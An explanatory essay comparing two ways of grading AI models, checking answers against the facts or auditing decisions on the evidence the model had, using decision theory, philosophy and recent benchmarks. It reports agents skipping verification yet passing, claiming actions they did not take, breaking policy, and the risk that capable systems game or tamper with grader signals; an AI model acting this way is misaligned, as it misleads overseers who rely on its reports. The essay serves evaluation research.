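# Judging a model's decisions on the evidence it had, and checking the facts independently

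## Two questions a grader can ask about a decision

In AI evaluation, a grader is a person or an AI model that scores what another model has said or done. A company may want to know whether its customer-service model handled a refund correctly, and a research group may want to compare several coding models on the same bugs. For a long time people did most of this work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shift to AI graders mainly to cost and speed. Human annotation is slow and expensive, annotators disagree, and developers now need verdicts continuously while they train a model. Simple automatic scores, such as a count of the phrases an output shares with a reference answer, are cheap but require a task with a fixed target. A language model can apply a written scoring guide to any number of open-ended outputs. Developers use the verdicts to rank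 models, to supply the reward signal in training, and to filter the synthetic data used to train later models.

The simplest kind of AI grader can be written as a function, ŷ = J(x, C) (You et al.), where x is the item being evaluated, C is the accompanying context, such as a scoring guide or a model answer, and ŷ is the verdict. The record is everything the grader receives about the case itself: the task, the documents, the tool outputs, the model's written reasoning and its actions. When the model is an agent, which uses software tools over many steps, the record can run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete log of one attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, while the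 outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

A grader can therefore ask whether the announcement was true and whether the agent had good reason to make it. A fact check compares an output with the world, or with an answer known to be right, so the grader looks for the reservation. A decision audit judges whether a choice was sound given the evidence the model had when it chose, so the grader looks at what the booking system returned before the agent spoke. If the system sent a confirmation and then silently dropped the booking, the agent's statement was false, but its decision to make the statement was reasonable.

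| | The reservation exists | There is no reservation |
|---|---|---|
| **The system had sent a confirmation, and the agent announced a booking** | Sound decision, good result | Sound decision, bad result: the system lost the booking afterwards |
| **The system had sent an error message, and the agent announced a booking anyway** | Poor decision, good result: the booking had gone through despite the error | Poor decision, bad result |

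The fact check sorts cases by column, and the decision audit sorts them by row. Helzner (2026) explains in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* why the two can give different results: the outcome of a choice usually depends on how some uncertainty resolves, which the chooser can't control.

Recent tests give some idea of how often agents reach a good result by a poor route. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which a coding agent's final patch passed the tests. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, repeatedly broke and repaired the same code, skipped verification or worked in a disordered sequence. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs but broke at least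 one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. Neither figure is an exact count of unsound decisions, because an agent that retries blindly may only be wasting effort, and one that acts without a required permission has broken a rule whatever evidence it had. The closest match to the poor-decision, good-result cell is the 126 of those 254 rule-breaking successes that contained an action or a message with no evidence behind it.

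### The formal difference

Decision theory offers a compact way to state the two standards. Let *w* be the state of the world, *e* the evidence the model has, *a* an action open to it, and *u(a, w)* the value of taking action *a* when the world is in state *w*. On the fact-relative standard, the best choice is the one that is best given how things really are:

> choose *a* to maximise *u(a, w)*

On the evidence-relative standard, the best choice is the one with the highest expected value, where each possible state counts in proportion to its probability on the evidence:

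> choose *a* to maximise E[*u(a, w)* | *e*] = Σ P(*w* | *e*) × *u(a, w)*, summed over all states *w*

To apply the first formula to a case, a grader has to find out the true state, *w*. The second formula sums over all possible states, so the grader needs only *e* and a judgment of how probable *e* makes each state. Both formulas also require *u*, so a grader that weighs failure differently from the model can disagree with its choice while agreeing about everything else.

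Suppose an agent maintains an online service and a software patch arrives. The agent can apply the patch now, test it first, or reject it. Based on the agent's evidence, the patch is 95% likely to be safe.

| Action | Value if the patch is safe (95%) | Value if it breaks the service (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now | +10 | −300 | −5.5 |
| Test first | +8 | −5 | 7.35 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

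The expected value of applying the patch at once is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 9.5 − 15 = −5.5. The expected value of testing it is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 5 = 7.6 − 0.25 = 7.35. Rejecting the patch yields 0 either way, so testing is the right choice on the evidence by a wide margin.

On the facts, testing is never the best choice. If the patch is safe, applying it at once scores 10 points and testing scores only 8, because the test takes time. If the patch is faulty, rejecting it scores 0 and testing scores −5. A grader that checks whether the agent took the best action on the facts will therefore mark an agent that tests every patch wrong every time, and will mark an agent that applies every patch without testing right in 95 cases out of 100. Yet over 100 such patches, the agent that never tests can expect to lose 550 points, while the agent that always tests can expect to gain 735.

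A gentler fact check would test only whether things went well. Both agents would pass it in the 95 ordinary cases, where the patch is safe, with the hasty agent scoring slightly higher. The strict check favours the hasty agent in those cases. Haste leads to a worse result only in the other five, where the hasty agent loses 300 points each time and the careful one loses 5.

The auditor does not need an exact probability here. If *p* is the probability that the patch is safe, applying is worth 310*p* − 300 and testing is worth 13*p* − 5. Testing is best for every *p* between about 38% and 99.3%. Two auditors who read the evidence as 90% and 98% will therefore reach the same verdict, and the precise figure matters only near the ends of that range. If an outage lost 30 points instead of 300, applying at once would be worth 8 at the same 95%, more than testing, and auditors would have less room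 to disagree about the probability.

Expected value also differs from consistency, which is a weaker standard. Helzner uses the same rule under its usual name, subjective expected utility, and measures how closely an agent's choices follow from its *own* probabilities and values, on a scale from random choice to perfect maximisation. An agent that was certain the patch was safe would be perfectly consistent in applying it, however little its evidence justified that certainty.

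### Two doctors

The structure of the patch example comes from moral philosophy, where the usual decision maker is a doctor. *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) adapts the simpler of two well-known cases from Frank Jackson. A patient will die without prompt treatment. After considering the evidence carefully, the doctor concludes that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him. In fact, B will cure him and A will kill him. Objectivists about "ought" hold that she ought therefore to give B. Perspectivists hold that she ought to give A, because what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs or her evidence.

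People's intuitions about that case differ. Jackson's own case, from 1991, is harder for the objectivist to answer. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. She should give drug A, even though she knows that the best drug on the facts is B or C, not A.

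An objectivist can reply that Jill would deserve blame for giving B or C, but that this is separate from what she ought to do. Kiesewetter answers that this leaves Jill with nothing to guide her. Objectivists have traditionally assumed that people can act on their justified beliefs about what is objectively best, but Jill justifiably believes that drug A is not the best option. If she refused to give it for that reason, she would have to gamble with John's life to clear up his skin. Some objectivists accept that it can be rational to knowingly do what one ought not to do, when nothing else avoids the risk of something much worse. McHugh and Way (2017), in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, find this unnatural as an account of how people reason under uncertainty. A person in Jill's position thinks "this is the only way to avoid a serious risk, so I ought to do it",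 and does not conclude that she is doing something she ought not to do.

Testing the patch corresponds to drug A, and the two untested options correspond to B and C. The difference is that in the patch example, one of the risky options is very likely to turn out best. This brings out a rule that is easy to confuse with maximising expected value, which is to choose the option most likely to be best. Under this rule, one would apply the patch without testing it. Kiesewetter, following Jackson, points out that one would not choose drug A under this rule either.

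Perspectivism also has trouble explaining advice from people who know more, which Kiesewetter regards as its most serious difficulty. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure walks into Jill's office. The colleague will naturally say "You ought to give C", and the advice seems correct, although it rests on evidence that Jill did not have a moment before. Kiesewetter's solution depends on the time at which an "ought" judgment applies. A grader also knows more than the person who chose, but it usually arrives after the choice, when advice can no longer change anything. The difficulty therefore seems to be a weaker objection to judging a past decision on the evidence available at the time than to perspectivism as a general theory of "ought".

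### Facts, evidence and belief

Derek Parfit responded to such cases by distinguishing several senses of "wrong". The Philosophers' Magazine sets out the definitions from the seventh chapter of his *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

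In the magazine's example, a man takes candy from a baby for his own amusement, not knowing that the candy is poisoned. He saves the child's life, so his act is wrong relative to his beliefs but not relative to the facts. In a variation, a kinder man notices the words "poisonous to infants" on the candy but fails to draw the obvious conclusion, and he lets the baby keep it. He has done nothing wrong relative to his beliefs, but his act is wrong relative to his evidence and to the facts.

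The third sense matters to a grader because a model can misread its evidence and then act sensibly on the misreading. Suppose the maintenance agent's evidence supports 95% confidence that the patch is safe, but the agent is 99.9% confident. At that confidence, applying the patch has an expected value of 9.69 and testing about 7.99, so the agent applies the patch. The choice is right relative to its belief but wrong relative to its evidence. If the patch happens to be safe, the choice is also right relative to the facts.

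Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored these two steps separately. They had three small open-weight language models play five games of hidden information, including simplified forms of poker. At each move they asked the model for an action and, in a separate prompt, for the probabilities it would assign to the opponent's hidden state. In games this small, a computer can work out what a player should believe at each point, assuming the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. When the models played without memory of earlier play, their stated beliefs differed from the computed ones by 0.250 to 0.288, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap at all. Their actions fitted their stated beliefs little better than chance. The models put between 39% and 53% of the probability on a best response to the stated belief, against 36% to 38% for random play.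 Because the belief and the action came from separate prompts, a model may have acted on a belief it never stated. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, so these results may not hold for larger models. The method can still be used on them, though for few tasks outside games can a computer work out what the evidence supports.

The magazine lists "given the evidence available" and "given the evidence available to her" as different questions. A decision audit uses the second, so the grader considers only the evidence the model actually had. Otherwise the audit would become more like a fact check as the grader counted more things that the model could in principle have found out. The grader can still fault a model for failing to look. Whether to collect more evidence is itself a choice, and the grader can judge it on the evidence the model had at that moment. Applying the patch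 untested is such a choice, and it is a bad one at 95%.

### Judging what a model says

A model's statements raise the same issue as its actions. McHugh and Way extend the doctor cases to belief. On one view, a person may believe something if and only if it is true, and on the other, if and only if her evidence sufficiently supports it. Groundedness scoring, which rates claims by their support in the supplied documents, is close to the second view. When the evidence is insufficient either way, it seems sensible to suspend judgment. Doing so is sure to miss the truth, but like drug A, it may still be the right response.

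*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used real medical records to test 16 AI systems on audit questions about hospital patients. The systems could answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate" because data were missing, or "indeterminate" because the case was medically ambiguous. One patient had cirrhosis and fluid in the abdomen, and the chart showed no sign that anyone had sampled the fluid, so it could neither confirm nor rule out an infection there. The reference answer, which the grader treats as correct, was "indeterminate" because data were missing. Thirteen systems answered "yes" or "no", with stated confidence between 78% and 100%.

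Of those thirteen, only GPT-5.6 Sol flagged that a leading possibility had never been investigated. It took no prohibited shortcut, but it answered "no". Chatrath and colleagues treat this as sound reasoning that failed to produce the correct label. A decision audit would be harsher, because the system had noted the gap that called for deferral and gave a definite answer anyway, so its error was not bad luck. The three systems that answered "indeterminate" met none of the nine process criteria. The chart supported their verdict, but their work gave a grader no reason to think they had reached it by investigation. Across all 750 cases, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when a correct verdict counted only if the system had taken no prohibited shortcut.

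### What the grader knows and what the model knew

In the hospital case the grader and the systems worked from the same chart, but often one side has information the other lacks. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied how knowing the result of a decision sways people's ratings of it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, they sorted information by who has it. Actor Information is known only to the decision maker at the time of the decision, Judge Information is known only to the evaluator at the time of the evaluation, and Joint Information is known to both.

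In the patch example, the release notes are Joint Information because the agent read them and the grader can read them too. The news that the service went down the next morning is Judge Information. If the agent saw a warning on a status page that the log did not capture, the warning is Actor Information.

A decision audit should rest on everything the actor had, which means Joint and Actor Information together, and should give Judge Information no direct weight. This is hard because the grader cannot see Actor Information and must set aside Judge Information that it can see. Baron and Hershey avoided the first problem by giving their raters all the relevant information the decision maker had. An AI agent's log may omit some of that information, so someone grading from it may fault the agent for ignoring a risk it had ruled out, or excuse it for missing a warning it had seen. In a fact check,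 however, the grader should use Judge Information, because a grader that knows only what the model knew has nothing further to check the model's claims against.

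## The case for checking the facts

People who favour grading a model's answers against the facts argue from the consequences of those answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report that one model, asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, answered that there is normally a fee. There is none, and a reader who believes the answer may put off calling. The delay is equally dangerous whether the model guessed or drew a sensible conclusion from a misleading web page. Good arguments for the wrong answer would increase the danger, because more readers would believe it. Such errors are common enough to matter. Niwa and colleagues took claims from eleven older models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and 21% of the claims that the evidence could settle were false.

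A grader that has the correct answer is also harder to fool. Fluent reasoning can sway an AI judge, but the explanation that comes with a piece of code has no effect on whether the code passes a software test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that this matters most when developers optimise a system against the judge's verdicts. A judge that is occasionally wrong is still useful as an adviser, but if it has the final say over thousands of rounds of optimisation, the process will find and exploit its errors. The paper therefore recommends putting "checks that cannot be argued with" ahead of the judge. A reference answer gives this protection only if the grader follows it, which AI graders do not always do.

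### What a person wants from advice

Objectivists about "ought" have an argument that supports a similar conclusion. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, counts it among the best arguments for their view and credits it to Peter Graham. If a better-informed colleague's advice to Jill can be true without resting on her evidence, then what she ought to do must depend on the facts. Jill would consult a colleague to learn which drug will cure the patient, since she can work out alone which drug her own evidence favours. The same reasoning seems to apply to someone who asks a model for advice.

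Fox still rejects objectivism. He argues that a theory of what people ought to do must at least sometimes be able to guide someone to do what it requires because she recognises that it requires it. He thinks this could never happen if objectivism were true. He adds that objectivists who appeal to advice cannot easily give up on guidance, because nobody would ask for advice that could not guide them. Graham agrees that theories can guide action but denies that objectivism prevents this.

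Another difficulty is that advisers seldom know all the facts either. In *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, Björnsson and Finlay (2010) discuss a case in which ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B as water rises. The agent can block one shaft with sandbags or leave both open, and thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. An adviser knows more about how the water will flow but does not know where the miners are.

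| Action | Expected survivors on the agent's information | Expected survivors on the adviser's information |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 5 | 9 |
| Block shaft B | 5 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 5 |

According to the adviser's information, the attempt to block A will fail and let some water into both shafts, drowning one miner whichever shaft the miners are in. Each of the other options will save either all ten or none. The adviser should tell the agent to block A, even though both could work out that one of the other options is in fact better. Björnsson and Finlay suggest that a person deciding what to do wants to know what is best given something like the fullest information available by the time they must decide. This conclusion is more modest than the objectivist's. It gives a grader reason to use information the model lacked when asking whether advice served the user, but it does not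 make the best option on the facts the only acceptable answer.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer may be right in most places and wrong in one, so fact-checkers usually split it into separate claims. Older tests narrowed the task by checking claims against Wikipedia. FEVER (2018) used claims written by annotators, and FActScore (2023) used claims from model-written biographies. Niwa and colleagues used the open web instead.

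A language model first splits every sentence of an answer into claims that each state one thing. It replaces pronouns with names and restores any dates, causes or comparisons that the sentence left implicit, so that a checker can judge each claim without the rest of the answer. Niwa and colleagues obtained 1,913 usable claims from 170 answers this way. The model then writes a search query for each claim. The researchers kept at most ten pages from the top 30 results, all from a list of 1,397 domains belonging to bodies such as ministries, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites, where a checker might find someone else's verdict. The checker then marks the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, as of a stated date. Three professional annotators did this step for the benchmark, at about $7.50 per claim.

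AI checkers can take over the last step, but they are much better at it when someone has already found the evidence. Niwa and colleagues scored six models on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.31. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 when given only the claim, between 0.69 and 0.77 when also given the passage that settled it, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find that passage among up to ten pages. Four small open models also did far worse when they were shown the full answer the claim came from. One of them went from marking 54% of claims as supported to 93%, despite an instruction to judge the claim alone. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed little. So a fact check can lose its main advantage if the checker reads the argument along with the claim. In *DeepFact* (2026), a checker that runs its own detailed searches judged claims from long research reports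 with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the best fixed procedure.

Checking a fact is a different task from checking a citation, because a cited page may support a claim and still be wrong, and a true claim may carry a citation that does not support it. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) gives this as a reason for searching beyond the sources a report cites, and its checker marks each statement as right, wrong or unknown. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) ask for a verdict on the citation and another on the fact. To judge the citation, the grader may use only the source the report cited, which makes this a check of groundedness. To judge the fact, it may use all the evidence collected, but not its own memory. If it cannot retrieve a page, it must not treat the failure as evidence against the claim.

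### Comparing with a known answer

Matters are simpler when a question has one short answer that the grader can have in advance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 such questions on 42 topics to models that had no search tools. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and it records an admission of ignorance as not attempted. It needs to know nothing about coke. The headline score is

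> 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that is right with probability *q* therefore gains an average of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points by answering, before the score is multiplied by 100, and nothing by declining. It should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The grader checks only the facts, but over thousands of questions the score also reflects how well the model decides when to answer.

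At the launch in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three of 36 scored above zero. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads it with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong. When it does not answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon does so 4% of the time, the lowest share of any model.

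When the output is a program or an action, the grader can run the program or inspect what the action changed. Artificial Analysis also runs Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a separate set of tests for each research task, and EnterpriseOps-Gym, which grades office agents on the final state of the databases they worked on. These checks will pass some of the lucky successes that Sahoo and colleagues found among coding agents. A defender of fact checks can accept that, because the user still receives a patch that passes the tests.

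### Giving the grader the answer

Many tasks fall between these cases because they have a known solution, but a response can be better or worse in ways that a simple comparison misses. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proposed giving the grader privileged information, which is material that makes grading easier and that the graded model does not see. In Baron and Hershey's terms, this is Judge Information supplied deliberately. It can be a worked solution, a set of rating guidelines, a description of an image or a stored set of search results. In their illustration, a picture gives a wifi password as the value of an integral, and two models propose different numbers. A grader with the worked solution can check which response agrees with it instead of doing the integral.

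The method helped most where the graders were weakest. On Olympiad-level mathematics, Zhou and colleagues compared AI graders' preferences between pairs of solutions with those of human experts, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the worked solutions raised its correlation by 0.37, to 0.71. A simple program that compared only the final answers reached 0.60, so much of the benefit probably comes from knowing the answer. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, privileged information more than doubled the graders' correlation with the average human rating, raising it above the 0.55 achieved by an individual human rater. Reference answers contributed more to this improvement than guidelines or image descriptions did.

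Extra information also raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4% on RewardBench, where the grader must pick the response that people preferred. This result is weaker evidence for fact checking, because the extra information consisted of rating guidelines. The researchers had derived some of them from rated responses in the same test, so the grader was learning what the raters liked.

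The grader still favoured its own answers when it had privileged information. On Vibe-Eval, the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors consistent with a preference for longer answers fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, but the share consistent with a preference for its own answers went from 43.3% to 45.5%. All the graders were models from 2024, and stronger models may gain less from privileged information on the same problems.

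### A judge without the answer

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) offers evidence of what can go wrong when a judge has no reference answer. The study used records of 800 Open University students at four points in a course, from day 14 to day 112. For each student, six systems chose between a call from a tutor, extra material, a reminder, a lighter load and no action. Three of the systems used GPT-4o to make the choice, and the other three used small models trained for the task. Atkinson compared the choices with those of a fixed rule, the "oracle". Separately, an AI judge scored five of the systems on whether the action suited the student and whether the reasoning was usable. The judge was not told which system it was grading.

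| System | Average agreement with the rule | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: GPT-4o with retrieved text | 65% | 0.743 |
| B: GPT-4o with database queries | 56% | 0.818 |
| C: GPT-4o with a numerical profile | 87% | 0.899 |
| D: trained model, explained by GPT-4o | 95% | 0.849 |
| E: the same trained model, explained by a local model | 95% | 0.918 |

The judge scored B higher than A, although B agreed with the rule less often than any other system. Atkinson calls this the "Evaluation Gap" and attributes it to the judge favoring fluent prose. Comparing D and E supports that explanation, since they share a decision model but their explanations have different writers. Atkinson's stronger claim, that the judge cannot detect bad decisions, does not fit the table. The judge gave its top score to a system that tied for best on decisions, and it scored both A and B below the other three.

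The figures for C are also inconsistent. On day 56 the rule called for action on 29.9% of students, and C recommended it for 73.5%. C's recommendations must have differed from the rule for at least 43.6% of students, yet the main results report 89.8% agreement on that day. Elsewhere Atkinson puts the agreement at 51.9%, which would make C worse than B. The judge's scores also differ between parts of the paper, but B beats A in both versions.

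A larger problem is that nobody observed the result of any intervention. The rule stands in for real outcomes, and Atkinson describes it as what an adviser would do if they knew each student's final result. In practice, that result seldom changes the label. The rule prescribes no action for a student who passed, had a score of at least 60 and handed work in within three days. A student with the same record who went on to fail usually gets the same label, because "no action" is also the default. The result changes the label only for students with scores just above 60 and little online activity, or for those with several earlier attempts and a heavy load. The study therefore measures agreement with one researcher's policy, applied mostly to evidence the systems also had. GPT-4o was not told the policy's thresholds. When Atkinson rewrote A's prompt to include criteria and explain that most students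 need no help, agreement rose to between 88% and 94%, and the judge's score rose to 0.923.

Atkinson also heads the company that develops the trained system, and acknowledges that the inversion comes from one judge and one task. The study is reasonable evidence that a judge without the answer can prefer the worse of two decision-makers, but weak evidence that only real outcomes would have shown the difference, since the rule that showed it hardly used them.

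### When there is no answer to check against

Often the grader can't find an answer. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web sources. In a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were true, and the evidence could not settle another 30.5%. The unsettled claims may be obscure truths or plausible inventions. Defenders of fact checks reply that a grader should mark such claims as unknown and not count them as errors. This is fair to the model, but it leaves almost a third of the claims without a grade. The same problem arises with decisions whose results lie in the future, and a developer who needs verdicts during training can't always wait for those results.

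Answers also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for instance when a company or a regulator changes its policy. They address this by attaching a date to every label and telling the checker that date. The label then stays correct for that date, but keeping a benchmark current requires new evidence and new labels, and the original set cost about $14,000. Zhou and colleagues point out that a program can refresh stored search results cheaply, which helps when a grader can use those results without a human verdict.

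Even a known outcome may reveal little about the policy behind it. In the patch example, there is a 60% chance that ten patches in a row are all safe, in which case the agent that never tests comes out ahead. Over 100 patches, that chance falls to 0.6%. Supporters of checking the facts can therefore answer that when outcomes are noisy, evaluators should collect more of them. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a simulated supply-management task for agents, averages its reference result over 20 runs, which reduces the standard error to 0.2–1.8% of the reference cost, but few real decisions can be repeated 20 times.

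Repeating the test also cannot show whether a model fell short because its policy was bad or because it lacked information. If the reference policy can see things that the model cannot, the model may fall short every time without making a mistake. *STOCKTAKE* avoids this by giving its reference policy the same stream of observations as the model, without access to the hidden state. The reference policy still has an advantage because it knows the exact probabilities that govern the simulation, while the model has only a description in words.

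## The case for judging by the evidence the model had

A grader that judges each choice on the evidence behind it does not need to average out luck. It can fault an agent for applying an untested patch the first time this happens, before anyone knows whether the patch was safe. This matters most in training, where the grade becomes the reward. If training rewards good results, an agent that skips a check and still gets a good result receives the same reward as one that makes the check. When failures are rare, skipping the check will usually lead to a good result, so training encourages the agent to skip the next one.

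Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much of this conduct a results-based score misses. They ran three models on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's flight bookings or shop orders under a written company policy. An AI judge then checked whether the agent acted within the policy, described the policy correctly to the customer, did what it claimed to have done, and quoted prices and dates that matched the output of its tools. Each of these checks compares one part of the record with another. Two further checks covered the customer's stated wishes and questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% on results alone. When a success also had to pass every check, Kimi scored 27% and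 Mistral 16%.

The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the flight tasks and agreed with the judge on 94–95% of them. However, they had given the judge the correct solution to each task along with the record, so the study does not show how well a judge would do with the record alone.

Not every broken rule is a reckless bet. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of runs with perfect outcome scores on a later version of the same benchmark, found that 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but puts nobody at risk. In 11 instances the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. One of those sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, but whether the shortcut was reckless depends on how reliable the model is at sums of that size.

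### Ought's argument for supervising the process

A grader can also judge a choice when nobody will know the result in time. This was half the argument that Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit, made in 2022 for supervising how a system reaches its answers instead of how the answers turn out. Developers can't easily collect outcomes for 30-year forecasts or government policies, but a person can often tell whether the steps make sense. Ought compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

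The other half of the argument concerned safety. A measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and tampering with the measurement may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the task. In Ought's example, a developer could train an AI business adviser on financial returns, so that it learns to make choices that look good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate choices that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly.

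Ought proposed a way to build systems as well as a way to grade them. It wanted systems made of separately trained parts whose roles people could understand. It conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on the final result had beaten more structured ones, and that developers can almost always improve any single metric by training the whole system this way.

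The case for judging steps is weaker without the modular design, but it still holds. A supervisor's approval is also a stand-in, and a model could learn to write steps that only look sensible. Its written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. *GroundEval* (2026) avoids relying on that reasoning by grading only the agent's observable actions.

### Scoring claims against the documents

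The simplest evidence-based method now in use is groundedness scoring. The instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question-answering over company documents, show the usual steps. An AI judge splits the answer into claims and searches the retrieved passages for support. It marks each claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and computes

> score = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all claims

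An answer with six supported claims, two partially supported and two unsupported therefore scores 0.7. The same answer would score 0.6 under the stricter rule in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which requires the evidence to justify the full meaning of a claim. That rule also forbids the judge to use outside knowledge, whereas the *WinSyn* judge counts claims that are common knowledge as supported.

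A decision audit can accept a grounded answer that repeats an error in its source, as long as the model had no reason to distrust the source. *AuditKIT* (2026) adds a check that the documents were current on the date of the decision. This matters in banking, for example, where an answer may accurately repeat last year's rule. The model is at fault if it picked the old document from several, but it is hard to blame if a separate search system supplied only that document and the document had no date.

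A model can also score well by leaving things out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested briefings on motor races against the race data, combining the share of the model's claims that the data supported with the share of the relevant facts that the model stated. A briefing whose only claims are five of the twenty relevant facts scores 1 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second, for a harmonic mean of 0.4. An adviser can likewise leave out the one serious warning without making an unsupported claim.

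### When the documents do not contain the answer

Groundedness scores can go wrong in the opposite direction when a model should admit a gap in its material. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave two models three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the material covers only the first two parts, a good response answers those and says that it can't answer the third.

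Mohammadi scored twenty responses with RAGAS, a groundedness metric that measures the share of a response's statements that the context supports. Every response scored below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the reference material did not state them. It also counted advice and arithmetic on figures in the material as unsupported.

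Suppose a response makes two supported statements and then admits that the material doesn't cover the third part of the question. If the scorer counts the admission as a third, unsupported statement, the response gets 2/3. A response that invents a figure for the third part also gets 2/3, and one that silently ignores it gets 1. Training on this score would teach a model not to mention gaps. Mohammadi considers RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context, unsuitable where withholding an answer is correct, but does not regard this as a flaw in RAGAS. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, instead count an admission of missing evidence as faithful when the question is unanswerable.

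Mohammadi's own method gives each part of the question a separate verdict. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and admit any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no".

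Exaggerations are hard to grade. The original judge found unsupported additions in 2% of the covered parts of Haiku's instructed answers, while a stronger judge found them in 17%. The study had only 30 cases, and one person wrote both the cases and the labels, so the rates are less informative than the scoring problem it exposed.

The effect of that one sentence also raises the question of what counts as a model's evidence. A model that learned a university's usual entry requirements in training has some evidence about them, even if the supplied document omits them. Using that knowledge may be reasonable unless the user or developer has told the model to stay within the document. Groundedness scoring excludes that knowledge, so it is narrower than the evidence-relative standard.

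### Following an agent step by step

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, apply the groundedness test to an agent's reasoning as well as its answers. At each step of a run, the agent writes a thought, chooses a tool, gives it an input and receives an output. Their method, TRACE, stores the last three as a piece of evidence, so that after *t* steps the "evidence bank" is

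> *Eₜ* = {*e₁*, *e₂*, …, *eₜ*}, where each *e* = (tool, input, output)

A grading model then decides whether the thought at step *t* follows from *Eₜ₋₁*, the evidence collected before it. The agent's hallucination rate is the share of its thoughts that fail this test. A guess that a later search confirms still counts against the agent, because the agent had no evidence for it at the time. The bank contains no thoughts, so the agent can't turn a guess into evidence by repeating it.

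To test the method, Kim and colleagues took correct runs from an existing benchmark and had GPT-4o insert flaws, including unfounded thoughts. Five grading models classified between 93.8% and 96.0% of steps correctly with the evidence bank, and between 89.0% and 94.7% when they read the run without it. The bank added seven percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and almost nothing for o3-mini. High accuracy was easier to reach because most steps were sound. Only 251 of the 761 runs contained inserted hallucinations. If each of those had one unfounded thought in four steps, a grader that never flagged anything would be right about 92% of the time. Flaws that GPT-4o inserted on request may also be easier to spot than mistakes an agent makes on its own.

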